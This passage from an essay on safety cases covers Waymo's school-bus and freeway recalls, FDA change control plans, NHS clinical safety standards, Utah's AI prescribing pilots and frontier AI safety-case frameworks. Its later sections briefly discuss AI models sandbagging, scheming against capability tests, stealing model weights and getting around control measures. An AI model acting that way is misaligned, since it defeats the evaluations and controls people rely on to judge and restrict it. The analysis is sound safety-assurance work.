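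The incident also complicates Koopman's advice after the Cruise crash that the car should wait for remote staff before moving. The Waymo car in Austin did wait. Remote staff can introduce bad decisions as well as prevent the software from making them, so the safety case also has to cover the agent's screen, training and workload. Remote assistance worked much better eleven days later, after a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This was close to what Koopman had recommended and very different from what happened in the Cruise crash.

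### Where the inquiries stood in late 2026

Talk1370 reported that a further violation in Austin, on 25 March 2026, became part of the NTSB's investigation. As of November, the NTSB had not published its findings on the cause. Koopman had expected the final report to take one to two years.

NHTSA closed its first inquiry on 6 November and replaced it with a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential. If the total includes the 12 citations in Waymo's recall notice, all from before the update was complete, at least 13 incidents came afterwards.

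Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the autumn of 2025 fell within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. There were roughly 20 weeks of school from the end of March to early November 2026, so at the old rate Waymo would have expected about 33 citations. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of receiving none would be about 4%.

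The calculation assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that cameras and police were as likely to catch a violation. It also counts only citations, whereas NHTSA has been asking about every incident Waymo knows of. But if Waymo's statement is accurate, something it did after January probably worked. Even so, the problem continued for several months after Waymo had declared it fixed.

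### Recalls for newly found behaviour

Flooded roads were a problem as well as school buses. In the spring of 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an unoccupied car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. According to NHTSA, Waymo limited where the cars could operate while it developed a permanent remedy.

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice after its cars entered closed construction zones. The first restriction followed a review of six events from April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and it lasted until Waymo had put extra precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning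 to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that NHTSA's notice for the next recall lists at least eight more such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered coned-off lanes. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into active construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV also mentioned a car on Highway 280 and highway patrol officers trying to slow traffic. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt near the construction site, and it restricted its freeway service in other states while it evaluated the cars' performance.

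On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

In several of these defects, a sensible objective took priority when it should not have. Waymo attributed the freeway entries partly to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Its cars passed school buses because keeping out of the way took priority over staying stopped. At Cruise, clearing the lane took priority over staying still after a collision.

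Safety engineers could search for this kind of hazard systematically, even though they cannot list every scene on a road. They could list the objectives they have given the car and ask, for each pair, which should take priority and when. Twenty objectives make 190 pairs, which is a few weeks' work for a small team. The search would miss some hazards, because each pair can conflict in many circumstances and because some cars failed to recognise a construction zone, which is not a conflict between objectives. The team would also have to review the pairs again after an update like the one in August 2025, even though that update changed neither objective.

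### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo published an outline of its safety case in 2023. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under that claim, the company deals separately with hazards from the car's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It judges a new version of the software against acceptance criteria before release, then checks its predictions against data from the road.

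Waymo rightly acknowledges that it must show both that its set of criteria is sufficient and that the software meets each one. But this approach moves the completeness problem from the hazards to the criteria, and a release that passed Waymo's process in August 2025 still drove past school buses. Either no criterion covered the behaviour closely enough, or the tests for it did not include the situations where it occurred. Waymo has not published enough to tell which.

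Waymo advertises a 92% reduction in crashes involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, found the same reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with human drivers in the same cities. BGR also cites an analysis by the news site Ars Technica that attributed the great majority of Waymo's reported crashes to human drivers.

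This is a strong record, and the reduction is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a lot. But the study ends seven months before the August release, so it is not direct evidence about the software that passed the buses.

### Whether a good average answers a recurring hazard

When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Waymo also said in its recall notice that the cars' pedestrian detection systems had kept working as they passed the buses.

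The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a car that passes a stopped school bus hits a child once in every 1,000 passes. At 25 passes a year, the company would expect one such accident in 40 years, and until one happened, its crash statistics would look the same as if there were no risk. By the 3/*n* rule, 25 passes without a collision show only that the chance of hitting a child is probably below about 12% per pass. The true figure may be far lower, since the cars can still brake for a child they detect, but Waymo would need other evidence to show this, such as simulations or tests with dummies.

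Peña's second argument is more interesting because it concerns the specific hazard rather than the average. Human drivers do often pass stopped school buses. According to School Bus Fleet, the Austin district has reported thousands of violations in a school year, the vast majority by people. If the total were 5,000, Waymo's 25 would be half a percent. Waymo's cars would then be better than human drivers only if they made up more than half a percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin.

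Nobody outside Waymo seems to know whether its cars illegally pass stopped school buses more or less often than human drivers do. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate the rate. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* puts Waymo's violation rate at perhaps ten times the human one, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not give the calculation. The opposite claim, that Waymo's rate is lower, also comes without a calculation.

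Koopman also argues that a person who broke the school bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. An American driver covers about 260 miles a week, so a fleet that covers two million does the driving of some 7,700 people, and among that many people a few dozen violations would surprise nobody. But he is right that the same software drives every car. When 7,700 people drive, their mistakes are mostly their own, whereas one bad release can put the same mistake into the whole fleet in a few weeks. (A good correction spreads just as fast, which is a real advantage of robotaxis.)

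A reader of Koopman's post asked whether robotaxis are worth having if they save many lives overall but do worse in a few rare situations. They might well be, if the only alternative to robotaxis with this defect were no robotaxis at all. But the Austin school district asked Waymo only to stay away for a few hours on school days, and Koopman lists other measures the company could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Waymo could have kept nearly all the benefit of its good average and also removed most of this hazard.

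Under the ALARP test, the average record therefore matters little. Losing a few hours of fares in one city is not obviously disproportionate to the risk of hitting a child. Waymo's best answer would be that during a pause its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass buses. If its cars were safer around buses than human drivers, a pause would have made children slightly less safe. That reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on the rate per encounter, which Waymo has not published.

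### How the cases compare

| | Cruise's pullover | Waymo and school buses | Waymo and closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Seconds for remote staff, over six hours for the crisis team | Weeks: first known event on 22 September 2025, behaviour identified in October | Nine days from the first event reviewed to the start of the company's review |
| Who detected it | Contractors in Arizona | Waymo's monitoring, the media and cameras on school buses | Waymo in the spring; California also intervened in November |
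| Did operation continue? | Yes, for 22 days, until California suspended the permits | Yes, including at school times | Waymo restricted freeway driving, resumed it, and then lost access in California |
| Did the fix work? | Cruise never tested it at scale in driverless service | Not at first; no citations since March 2026, by Waymo's account | No: cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |

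Waymo behaved far better than Cruise after the event. It traced the fault to a particular release, reported it and told the regulator how many citations it had received. It was also willing to suspend freeway driving, which makes its refusal to suspend driving during school hours harder to understand. But its repairs did not work. For both buses and freeways, Waymo returned cars to service or kept them there based on its own validation, and further incidents on public roads showed that the validation had missed something.

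A stricter rule would treat the hazard as open until operating data showed it had been resolved. At the autumn's rate of 1.6 citations a week, 13 days without a citation would have been reasonable evidence that the November update had some effect, but showing that it had removed 90% of the problem would have taken about four months without one. Waymo decided on its recall 15 days after finishing the update, and described the remedy as complete. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, Waymo should have treated the claim that its cars stop for school buses as unsupported over the winter, and kept the cars away from the buses or under supervision until there was enough evidence.

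Such a rule works only if someone counts the violations. Most of the public reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras. Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. A city with neither cameras nor witnesses would have had no violations on record, even if the cars were committing them.

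## Medical software that is approved together with its future changes

In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs new FDA permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Such a rule might have delayed the Waymo update that sent cars past school buses, but it also delays improvements. Europe has a similar rule. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule's costs often lead makers of medical AI to leave the model unchanged once it is on sale.

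A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a device together with a list of future changes to it. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts. The newer version also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

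An incomplete list of permitted changes is safer than an incomplete list of hazards, because the maker must go back to the FDA before making a significant change that isn't in the plan, whereas nobody controls a hazard that is missing from the hazard log. The maker can also list every change it intends to make, because it decides what they are.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from other scanner models, and adding a simple input such as the patient's age. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. The description also states how often updates will come, whether the software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

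The modification protocol describes how, for each change, the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against specified pass marks, release the update, inform users, and monitor the result. If a change fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records this and does not release the change.

The tests compare the new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up across updates. If a protocol compared each version only with the one before, and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy each time, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points without failing a test.

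The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect on the rest of the device. Waymo's fault would have belonged in this assessment, since the August release changed one function and disrupted another. But the assessment is an ordinary hazard analysis, so it covers only the risks that the maker thinks of.

### Which changes need a new application

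One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend it to more models of X-ray machine. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the software catches 90% of misplaced tubes and the target is 94%.

The maker collects new X-rays, including some from the new machines, and sets aside test images that it never uses to train the model. Doctors establish the correct answer for each image by the method in the protocol. The maker retrains the model and tests it. With 100 test images of misplaced tubes, a score of 94% would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the improvement could be luck. With 1,000 images, the margin would be about 1.5 points. If the new version reaches the target and does equally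 well on images from the new machines, the maker updates the label, informs the hospitals and releases it without asking the FDA again.

| Device in the FDA's examples | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding tube software | Retrain to the target; add X-ray machines with equivalent results | No |
| Feeding tube software | Also detect a collapsed lung | Yes, although it uses the same images and is just as accurate |
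| Ventilator software | Retrain for a patient group named in the plan, but establish the correct answers by a different method | Yes, because the maker did not follow the protocol |
| Skin lesion software | Add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | No |
| Skin lesion software | Add a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | Offer a version to patients instead of doctors | Yes |

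Another example is closer to behaviour that nobody specified. A maker retrains software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can advertise this ability. Here the unexpected ability is useful and the maker happened to notice it, but software with a harmful new behaviour could pass every test in the protocol if none of them checked for that behaviour.

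### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by its developers, describes the first update. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the old version runs instead when those are missing.

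The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for the old one. It wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 patients without the disease, compared with 29 for the old one. The protocol required the developers to show that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse. It passed easily, since the 95% interval for the change in the share of cases found was −1.2 to +9.1 points.

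A ten-point margin is generous for software that originally found only 41% of cases, because a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The test patients also came from registries and trials that recruited between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them allows a fair comparison between versions, but it can't show how well either version works on current patients.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 of 168 (16.7%) for 2024 alone, so the two counts evidently cover different sets of devices. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*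 notes that the law does not specify how much detail the maker must give.

### Two safety cases for one product in England

The English health service relies on safety cases from both the maker and the user of health software, and has no list of pre-approved changes. Standard DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital, GP practice or care provider that puts the software into use. Each must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide both documents and a risk management plan before the service's clinical safety group authorises a release.

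AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical record, show why two cases are useful. The maker's log might list drafts that leave out an allergy, record "no chest pain" as "chest pain" or add a symptom the patient never mentioned. The maker can measure how often these errors occur in recorded consultations. A GP practice would add hazards that depend on its own premises and staff, such as a noisy room, a draft saved to the wrong patient's record, or doctors who stop reading the drafts.

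Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error and doctors catch nine out of ten of these errors. A practice with 200 consultations a day would file one uncorrected error every five days. If the doctors came to trust the tool and caught only half, it would file one every day. The software would not have changed, so the maker might see nothing wrong, but the practice could detect the problem by checking a few notes against recordings.

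The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not deal adequately with AI, including "ambient voice technologies" (tools that listen). In 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, makers, care providers and safety officers supported keeping the standards mandatory but consistently found the means of enforcing them insufficient. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

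Since 7 July 2025, health bodies have had to comply with new information standards, not just "have regard to" them. Since 5 February 2026, the law has also allowed the duty to extend to IT suppliers. But the weaker duty still applies to the 2018 versions of the standards, and NHS England expects to use the stronger powers when it revises them. Until then, a practice could adopt a note-taking tool with a thin safety case and face few consequences. A second document adds little protection if nobody reads the first, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

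### AMLAS and the requirements it starts from

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the English standards explain in much detail how to argue that a trained model is safe. Researchers at York developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages, each of which produces one part of a safety case in GSN, using a car's stop sign detector as the example.

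| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Defines the component's role and surroundings, and the safety requirements it must meet |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into terms that a team can measure on a model |
| 3. Data | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model and justifies how |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on inputs that were absent from the training data |
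| 6. Deployment | Checks that the component still meets its requirements inside the whole system |

In the first stage, the team requires the detector to find and correctly locate any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. In the second, the team translates this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of how well a model finds and locates objects. The model must reach this score in varying rain, fog, glare and light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. The levels listed for these six features make 1,728 combinations. The list is only an illustration, but it omits snow, which shows how easily a plausible list can be incomplete.

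The method starts from requirements that engineers have already derived from known hazards. In the first stage's diagram, Paterson and colleagues assume that those requirements were identified correctly, so the completeness claim K at the top of the argument has no support. They acknowledge this and leave the wider hazard analysis to other work.

AMLAS also covers only one component at a time. Waymo's school bus fault arose between components, so a safety case for the component that recognises buses could have been sound throughout. AMLAS is still a good way to fill in a change plan's protocol, which covers many of the same topics as stages 3 to 6. AMLAS would suit the feeding tube software better than a note-taking tool, since Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for traditional models such as image classifiers, not language models.

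### The Utah prescribing pilot

A maker can also limit what its system may do and reduce human supervision in stages. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

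Under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months. The agreement relaxes some state rules for Nolla and incorporates the company's safety protocol, but states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Patients who are physically harmed can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive.

Utah already had a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If no harm occurs in a stage, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the rate of harm.

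| Pilot | Patients without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of prior approval | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, end of full review | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, end of real-time review | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, end of full review | 1,250 | 0.24% |

These bounds are loose. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. If 10,000 people then used Nolla's service, the absence of harm in the first 500 would be compatible with harm to as many as 60 of them. Doctronic's bound is lower, but 1,250 patients spread over 192 drugs is only six or seven per drug, far too few to learn much about any one drug.

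Even these figures overstate the AI's safety, because in the first stage a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. A hundred patients without harm is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctor together. The number of prescriptions the doctor had to change would be more informative about the AI alone. If a new model is introduced after the 500th patient, the count ought to restart, as with robotaxi software, or full review ought at least to return for a while.

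The weekly sample is weaker still. If doctors check 2% of prescriptions, about 50 faulty ones go out for each one they see. The sample may catch a common error, but a rare one could go unnoticed for most of the year.

Most of the pilot's safety therefore comes from the short list of drugs. A 0.6% chance of a rash is tolerable, but a 0.6% chance of a serious bleed from a blood thinner would not be. Limiting the AI to mild treatments caps the harm from choosing the wrong one, even when nobody predicted the error, but it does not cap the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless while the real disease goes untreated.

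### When the patients change and the software does not

A change plan restricts the maker, and a drug list restricts the software, but neither restricts which patients are tested or how doctors use the software. Fibresolve's new version flagged 63 of its 300 test patients, of whom 37, or 59%, had the disease. Suppose hospitals started using it on a broader group in which only 5% have the disease. If it stayed as accurate on both sick and healthy patients, it would flag about 22 of the 50 sick patients in every 1,000 and about 114 of the other 950, so about five in six alarms would be false. The plan would not require a new application, because the maker would not have changed the software.

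A fixed model also becomes less accurate as patients, medical practice and measuring equipment change, so forbidding changes would not solve the problem. Freyer and colleagues welcome change plans but object that they cover only what the maker can anticipate when it applies for approval. A plan can still make some provision for this drift. The FDA suggests that makers specify in the protocol what would trigger retraining, such as a measured shift in the data, and asks how they would respond to previously unknown risks.

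Accuracy can be difficult to measure after release, however. In Fibresolve's test, surgical tissue was available for 95% of patients. The software is meant to help doctors reach a diagnosis before surgery, so the better it works, the fewer confirmed diagnoses the maker will have to check it against. A simpler indicator would be the share of patients it flags, which falls from 21% to 14% in the example. Any hospital could calculate that share without knowing who has the disease, and a sudden change would be a reason to investigate.

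The FDA also asks whether the maker could return devices to an earlier version. That is a good way to fix a bad update, but it won't help much when the patient population has changed, because the developers trained the earlier version on data from the old population too.

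## The cyber inability template and safety cases that update themselves

A medical device has an intended use, which limits what can go wrong with it, but a frontier AI model may be used for tasks as different as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a system individually, but they still recommend safety cases.

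By October 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and four had done so. These company-wide policies name dangerous capabilities and set the thresholds at which the company will add protections. A framework commits the company to act if a model crosses a threshold, but it does not necessarily show that a model below the threshold is safe. Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to provide that justification. They also thought that regulators would struggle to write detailed rules for a technology that changes so quickly, and that the few companies building frontier models could afford the work. They acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

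Policymakers had meanwhile begun to ask developers for proof of safety without specifying what would count as proof. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give the example of a California bill that called for a "positive safety determination". With their framework, they tried to describe what a developer could submit.

### Four kinds of argument

The framework's structure is based on FMEA, but it starts from a few catastrophic outcomes instead of a list of parts. For example, terrorists might use the model to develop a biological weapon, or the model might steal the files of a more powerful model. For each outcome, the developer chooses among four kinds of argument.

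| Argument | What the developer claims | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without restrictions | The model has or gains the necessary ability |
| Control, or safeguards | The model could cause the harm, but the measures around it prevent this | Users or the model get around the measures |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably will not | The model behaves differently in use than in tests |
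| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | The adviser is mistaken or dishonest |

An inability argument has an advantage when nobody can list the hazards. A model that cannot write a working program cannot write any kind of malware, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Clymer and colleagues judge GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and readers can accept that judgment without a hazard log. But this works only while the model is far too weak to be dangerous. Once it can do some dangerous things and not others, the developer needs a list of hazards again to know which abilities to test for.

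Clymer and colleagues therefore rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak on "scalability", or how well they apply to more powerful systems. They expect that an AI able to automate half the cognitive work (by value) in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities.

They also accept that a red team, the people a developer asks to attack its own system, will miss some routes to harm. The developer claims only that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, which is weaker than a claim of completeness and easier to check. If outsiders report 30 ways around a model's safeguards after release, and the red team already knew 24 of them, it had found 80% of the reported methods. This figure doesn't account for methods that attackers keep to themselves.

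### From cyber risk to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in CAE notation. They meant it as a proof of concept for 2024 models, and it gives examples where a real safety case would need full lists.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues sensibly set no number for "unacceptable", because a number would suggest more precision than current evaluations can provide. Buhl and colleagues had sketched a limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, but by the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

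The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, since any attack that isn't conventional is novel. However, all unforeseen attacks then fall into the novel category, and the developer still has to deal with them there.

In the conventional branch, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is more reliable for people than for AI models, which can fail at something simple yet succeed at something experts find hard.

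The developer cannot test real attacks on power stations, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises as proxy tasks. In these, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. People at different skill levels do the same exercises to provide a baseline. Suppose non-experts with internet access solve 10% of them and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts using the model solve 25%, and the model alone solves no more, the developer concludes that the model does not turn a non-expert into an apprentice.

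The final step is to show that the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. Prompts, software tools and extra training can all raise a model's score greatly. If someone later builds a tool that lets the same model solve 45% of the exercises, the claim was false from the start, and the original 25% reflected how hard the evaluators had tried. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024, but a developer would need new evidence to say the same of a current model.

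| Step | What could defeat it | Support for the claim that nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List the risk models | An unlisted route to harm, such as a method that governments keep secret | Earlier research and outside reviewers |
| Choose the proxy tasks and pass marks | Unrepresentative tasks, perhaps chosen under commercial pressure because the model fails them | None; the authors assume it |
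| Choose how to run the tests | Attackers combine the model with other software in a way that nobody tested | Expert opinion |
| Get the model's best performance | Weak elicitation, sandbagging, or attackers with better training data | None; the authors assume it |

The cyber inability argument makes a completeness claim at every step, whereas the infusion pump's argument made only one, K. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and write that dealing with such uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

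The pass marks are also weak because they measure skill but not the number of attempts. A non-expert who used the model and had a 1% chance of breaking into any one hospital network would look harmless in most tests. If the same person tried 200 similar networks, and the attempts were independent, they would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks for future research.

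### Attacks that nobody has seen before

A developer can't test whether a model can carry out an attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on three measures after release: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

These measures do not show that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, which is the claim they are meant to support. At best they show that the company would notice an attack and respond after someone had already been harmed. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism, that the template attaches evidence to this claim without an argument connecting the two. A more accurate claim would state a limit on the damage an attack could do before the company responds.

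Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters here. Harm may happen faster than the monitoring can detect it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a popular model. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't effectively withdraw the model because other people have copies.

### How much confidence the template can support

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify these doubts using Assurance 2.0, the method whose defeater rules can change the pump's top claim from true to unsupported. They got a probability for each doubt from a panel of language models.

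The panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing 40 roles, such as economist or futurist. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and could then revise its own. This repeated until the answers were close together, for at most five rounds. Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning events it rated at 70%, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time.

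Calibration is only part of good forecasting. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling which events will happen. The panel did tend to give less extreme answers than the human forecasters. Fifty copies of one model also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people.

The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be true.

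| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better data for training the model than evaluators do | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose favourable tasks | 66% |
| Evaluators don't know about all the ways to enhance a model | 62% |
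| The model schemes and resists the training meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

If these doubts were independent, the chance that all eight were false would be about 0.03%. That would be far too low for a finished safety case, but the template is unfinished, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve or reduce most of the doubts. The figures varied little when they ran the panel again, so the method is repeatable, but the panel could still be biased.

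Barrett and colleagues' most useful result does not depend on the panel. It concerns one small part of the argument for novel attacks, the claim that the company would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depends on the company detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting down the model within one more. Barrett and colleagues gave these three subclaims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also assigned probabilities to the four side claims that justify the steps in the argument.

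Multiplying all seven probabilities gives only 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts instead gives more than 100% doubt, and so no confidence at all. To have 95% confidence in the claim, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 50 components, it would need about 99.9% in each. (Multiplication assumes that the components are independent. Adding up the doubts gives a safe lower limit whether they are or not, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption there too.)

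It is hard to imagine being 99.3% sure that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because splitting a claim into more steps adds more numbers to multiply. Barrett and colleagues recognise this and recommend the process more than the numbers. They want the case's writers to face opponents, some from outside the company, whose job is to find flaws in it. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

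They also found a problem that more accurate numbers won't solve. If monitoring might miss a novel attack, Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the remaining risk before accepting it, but nobody can estimate the severity or likelihood of an attack no one has thought of. Barrett and colleagues tentatively suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that people can withstand an attack whatever form it takes.

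### Keeping a safety case up to date

The seven-day claim holds only if a company can revise its safety case within days. Aviation researchers had been working on faster revision for a decade. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that engineers keep revising while the system is in use. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor data about those points, analyse them, and respond by changing the system or the argument. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney contrasts this with the common perception that people get a safety case approved and then forget about it.

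One reason to keep checking is "practical drift". *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) illustrates this with an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway. To get more aircraft through, staff might let it stray a little further from the centre line before a safety system intervenes. Nothing bad happens, so they relax another limit. The aircraft still seems safe, but the risk is now higher than the regulator approved. An AI company could drift in the same way if it loosened a filter after every month without an incident.

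A safety performance indicator has a measurement and a threshold, and Denney and Pai add the amount of use over which events are counted. One indicator for the aircraft is that it leaves the side of the runway at most once per million taxi operations. Because such accidents are so rare, Denney and Pai also set indicators for the individual protections, such as how often the aircraft fails to disengage the neural network when it should.

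Carmen Cârlan and colleagues brought these ideas to frontier AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), using the cyber template as their example. They combine safety performance indicators with "checkable" safety arguments. As in the live safety case for self-driving cars, each claim links to the information it depends on, so software can detect when the two no longer match.

### What happens when an indicator crosses its threshold

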